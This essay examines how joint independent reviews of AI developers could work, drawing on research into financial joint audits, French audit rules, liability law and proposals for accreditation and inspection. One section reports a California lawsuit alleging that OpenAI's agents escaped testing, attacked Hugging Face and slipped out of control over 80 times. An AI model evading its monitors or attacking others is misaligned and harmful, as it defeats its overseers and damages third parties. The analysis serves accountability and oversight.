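A review by Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021) for the Dutch finance ministry found that the vast majority of studies detect no effect on audit quality. Many of these studies measure abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on accounting estimates and that its ordinary business does not explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures and the auditor is letting them. One study compared Danish companies before and after the rule ended, another compared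 France with Italy and Britain, and neither found a significant difference. In a Danish survey, most finance directors also thought one Big Four firm delivered the same quality as a pair.

Two studies did find an improvement. One covered only 32 Egyptian companies. The other was set in Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary, so the companies that chose them may already have been more careful. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that academic experts made a similar suggestion, that a good company might pay for a joint audit to advertise its quality. An AI developer that volunteers for a joint review might likewise already keep its promises, and its good result would then be little guide to what the second reviewer added.

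The most direct evidence of free-riding comes from an experiment by Hoos and colleagues (2019). They asked senior auditors and partners at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some expected an internal review of their work, some worked as joint auditors and some expected no review. All three groups considered about the same number of facts and took about the same time, but the joint auditors were the least sceptical and those facing an internal review were the most. The researchers suggested that joint auditors may feel less accountable because another firm shares the consequences. If so, a general firm's own quality reviewer could do more to keep its team sceptical than the specialist does.

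More recently, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, studied a large sample of European companies and concluded that joint audits improve quality by reducing the risk of a wrong opinion. They also found better quality in joint audits when they examined how readily auditors warn that a company may not survive. The higher fees for joint audits reflected additional effort, which contradicts the idea that two firms will generally do less work than one.

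These findings are hard to reconcile, partly because nobody can observe audit quality directly. Accruals and warnings about survival each capture part of it, and a joint audit could improve one without changing the other. Most studies find that joint audits cost more, but the extra money could pay for more testing, for meetings between the firms, or for the risk each firm takes by signing the other's work. Biswas and colleagues are right to check the fees against a separate measure, but one recent study is not enough to overturn the many that found no effect. The accounting research gives reason to doubt the value of paying two firms to repeat each other's work. Because none of it concerns reviewers with different kinds of expertise, we can learn much less from it about paying a specialist to do work that the general firm can't do.

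### How France divides the work

France's audit regulator at the time, H3C, told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that two firms are harder for management to pressure than one and less likely to collude with it. It also said that if one firm leaves, the other still knows the company. H3C had done no empirical study of these benefits, and it was the only regulator consulted that took a clearly positive view of joint audits.

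The French rules at least address free-riding. Each auditor has to understand the company, assess the risk of a major error and analyse the figures itself. The two then plan the audit together, divide the detailed tests and review each other's work. H3C's inspectors check that neither firm has simply signed off on the other's work. They presume that a split of hours and fees within 60–40 is balanced. A split beyond 70–30 needs a justification, and one of 90–10 or more is never acceptable.

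Copying these percentages would not help a joint AI review, because two weeks the specialist spends on a biological test might matter more than six months of reading meeting minutes. Dijkgraaf and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Haak and colleagues, which found that dividing the work more evenly lowered audit quality, perhaps because of free-riding and poor communication.

The French division of tasks is more useful. A general firm and a specialist could independently list the ways the company might have broken its promises. They would then divide the tests and question each other about the results. The specialist might notice that the general firm's list omits models used only inside the company. If they drew up one list together, either could assume that the other had thought of everything.

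Some deliberate overlap would also help the firms estimate how many breaches they had missed. Suppose both independently review the same incident records. Each finds 14 breaches, and 10 of these appear on both lists, so together they have found 18. The second firm found 10 of the first firm's 14, so its catch rate seems to be about 71%. If it caught the same share of all breaches, the total would be 14 ÷ (10/14), or about 20, and roughly two would still be undetected.

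The calculation fails if the firms share notes. If there are 20 breaches and both firms report the same 14 because one copied the other, it gives a total of 14, which would mean they missed none. The total is also too low if some breaches are harder for both firms to find. Agreement between the firms is therefore good evidence only if someone can confirm that they worked separately.

### Working out whose mistake it was

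In the invented case of the biological test, the specialist found that a company had allowed its sixth model one attempt at each problem instead of ten. Suppose the reviewers had missed this and given the company an unmodified conclusion, and the error was discovered three months later.

If the specialist never asked how many attempts the testers had allowed, it made an elementary mistake in its own field. The lead reviewer would still be responsible for the conclusion and would have to show that it had questioned the specialist's methods. If the specialist had reported the problem and the lead had left it out, the lead would be at fault. If the company had forged logs showing ten attempts, it would bear most of the blame, but the general firm would have to explain why its checks on the logs missed the forgery.

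Reviewers can also reach a wrong conclusion without being careless. If they sample 59 approvals, a control that fails 5% of the time still has about a one-in-20 chance of passing. Anyone judging the reviewers should therefore consider the work they did as well as whether their conclusion was right. This requires good records of what each firm knew, which test it chose and what it told the other. Without them, the firms can give conflicting accounts after a failure, and an outsider has no way to tell which is true.

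### California's case against OpenAI

A developer remains responsible for its own statements, even when someone else has reviewed them. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first state suit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed parties, whom plaintiffs in California routinely include so that they can add defendants later.

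The suit relies partly on OpenAI's public statements. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins by alleging that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta calls these statements misleading. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

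These opening allegations concern general assurances and do not depend on a particular threshold or safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the unfair competition law as banning "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. The state therefore does not have to settle a dispute over wording, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, before arguing that a statement about safe testing misled people.

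Bonta's complaint, which gives only one side's allegations, asks a court to order OpenAI to change its testing, pay penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the independent reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

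Even so, the complaint is a useful guide to what a joint review of OpenAI should have covered. Reviewers who listed only the promises in the safety framework would have missed the public assurances that the state now calls misleading. Evaluators who tested only released models would have seen safeguards that, according to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes during training and experiments. The specialist would have needed to attack the test environment itself, and the general audit firm to trace what staff did with earlier warnings.

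The reviewers would also have needed a complete list of incidents. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Private reviewers don't have the subpoena power that Bonta had. If a company withholds the list, their main power is to refuse a clean conclusion, which works only if the company needs their signature.

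A review could also affect a lawsuit of this kind. If reviewers reported weak monitoring in May, their report would be strong evidence that the company knew about the problem in July. A favourable report might help the company argue that it had acted carefully, but the state could treat advertising based on that report as another misleading assurance. Some company lawyers will conclude that it is safer to promise less and commission narrower reviews. This is a drawback of enforcing safety statements, but without enforcement companies could advertise precautions without having to take them.

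### Who could sue the reviewers

A developer can usually sue its reviewer for breach of contract or negligence, within any limits the contract sets. But the developer may be content with a report that wrongly clears it. Outsiders, who have the strongest reason to complain, often have the weakest legal claims.

In California, the main precedent is *Bily v. Arthur Young*, a 1992 state supreme court decision about the audit of a computer maker. The court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can sue over a careless false statement in the audit report if the auditor meant them to rely on it, and a wider group can sue over deliberate deception. By analogy, a bank that the reviewers named as an intended user of a safety report might have a claim if it bought the model because of their conclusion, but a member of the public who saw the result in a newspaper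 probably would not have one.

This approach suits financial audits because investors usually lose money by relying on the accounts. But an unsafe model can harm people who never read a report or used the product. Hugging Face was attacked, but not because it trusted a reviewer's opinion of OpenAI. To sue a reviewer, it would probably have to argue that a careful report would have prevented the attack, and prove how OpenAI would have responded to the warning.

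If outsiders could sue both reviewers, the law would also have to decide how to divide the damages. Suppose a court awards $100 million and finds the general firm 80% at fault and the specialist 20%, but the specialist has only $5 million of its $20 million share. If each firm is liable for the full amount, the injured party can collect the missing $15 million from the general firm, which then pays $95 million. If each is liable only for its own share, the general firm pays $80 million and the injured party goes without the $15 million.

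Making each firm fully liable for the other's mistakes protects the injured party and gives the general firm a strong reason to supervise the specialist, but it also makes an inexperienced or poorly funded specialist a dangerous partner. In financial audits, joint auditors may charge a premium for this liability. An AI specialist's work is harder for the general firm to check than another accountant's, so the premium could be larger, or the firm might refuse the engagement. Separate liability makes specialists easier to hire but leaves part of the loss with whoever suffered the harm.

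### What an audit law has to settle

The Accord is voluntary. Reuters reports that some members of Congress propose requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. However, a security audit of a model could still leave most of a safety framework unexamined. A law also has to state who may carry out the audit, what makes an auditor independent, who checks the auditor's work, and what happens to an auditor who reaches a badly wrong conclusion.

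The EU's Digital Services Act settles the first two of these questions for large online platforms. Auditors need proven expertise in risk management and relevant technical skills. The EU's detailed rules let a consortium or a firm with subcontractors do the work, so a joint review would fit the law easily. Auditors can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. Their fees can't depend on the result, and they can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

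The Act is weaker on oversight of the auditors. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking its duties, but the Act did not create a dedicated body to license and inspect auditors. As a result, auditors in the first audits faced few immediate consequences for accepting a platform's lenient definitions or declining to give an opinion on the hardest duties. A law for AI developers that copied the independence rules without adding oversight could have the same problem.

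### Ways to hold reviewers to account

Accreditation is meant to prevent wrong conclusions by limiting who may give them. Brundage and colleagues want the organisations that evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. A general firm could qualify to lead a review without being allowed to judge a biological test, and a specialist could qualify for cybersecurity but not biosecurity. Buyers would learn more from this than from a single certificate for all AI auditors. Desai also favours accreditation where it is appropriate, and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work, though her company already sells accredited services.

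The main objection is that accreditors can assess a firm's qualifications more easily than its judgment on a difficult case. They would also need to know what good evaluation looks like while the methods are still changing. If they favoured established techniques, a new organisation with a better test could have trouble entering the market. If evaluators ran the programme, they might set rules that suited their own organisations. Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers, and accreditation fees would add to that risk.

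Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, because it no longer trusted auditors to supervise themselves. The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors. It would be a non-profit, free to work at the speed of the private sector except that the government would have final approval of its standards. Unlike accreditation alone, inspections could show whether a qualified firm had done a particular review properly. For a joint review, inspectors could read both firms' files and find anything that neither firm had checked.

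Such a body would have to recruit inspectors from the same small group of specialists who do the reviews, so some would be inspecting former colleagues or future employers. Developers would also have to trust one more organisation with their secrets. But there are few leading developers, which makes this less of an obstacle. If six companies each commissioned one review a year, a small team could inspect all six reviews on the developers' premises. The government's approval of standards could also become slow or political.

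Liability applies after a mistake and can compensate the people harmed. It also rewards care without requiring a regulator to predict every error, which is attractive in a new field. But a court can't easily decide whether an evaluator was negligent when there are no agreed evaluation methods. The harms could also be far larger than any reviewer could pay. An organisation worth $50 million would be no more deterred by possible damages of $100 billion than by damages of $1 billion. Fear of lawsuits may also make reviewers avoid hard questions, as Albert suspects it did in the European audits, because a report that concludes very little carries the least legal risk.

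A safe harbour protects a reviewer who follows agreed rules from some legal claims. Brundage and colleagues support targeted protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. The case for it is strongest when the developer brings the claim. An evaluator should not have to fear a lawsuit for breaking into a test system within the agreed limits, or for publishing an accurate finding that the developer dislikes.

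Protecting reviewers from claims by people harmed by a wrong report is harder to justify. It could persuade cautious firms to enter the field, but it would leave victims to bear the losses from those firms' mistakes. A reviewer could also qualify for protection by following an outdated checklist. If a recognised method allowed evaluators to give a model just one attempt at each biological problem, an evaluator might stop there even if it suspected that ten attempts would give a different answer. Any protection should therefore end when a reviewer knows of a serious weakness in its method and does not disclose it.

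Insurance could cover part of the cost of mistakes, and insurers would have a reason to check a reviewer's methods. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, so that buyers know whether they are covered. An insurer can price ordinary mistakes if it has many clients and a record of past claims, but it has neither for reviews of frontier developers. One disaster could also produce more claims than the insurer could pay.

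Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, insurers and philanthropists fund public assessments of the quality of audits. These assessments could start without a new law, and a poor one would hurt a reviewer whose business depends on its reputation. They would have little effect if developers preferred lenient reviewers. When governments buy AI systems, they could counter that preference by requiring reviews that meet a stated standard and refusing those from reviewers with a record of bad work.

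For the first joint reviews, inspecting the reviewers' work seems more useful than giving them unlimited liability. The lead firm should answer for the overall conclusion and the specialist for the accuracy of its own report, with damages capped for honest mistakes but not for fraud. An outside body should be able to read both firms' files, publish serious faults and bar a firm that repeats them. Under the cap, some victims would get no compensation from the reviewers, so the developer should remain fully liable for the harm it causes, whatever the reviewers concluded.
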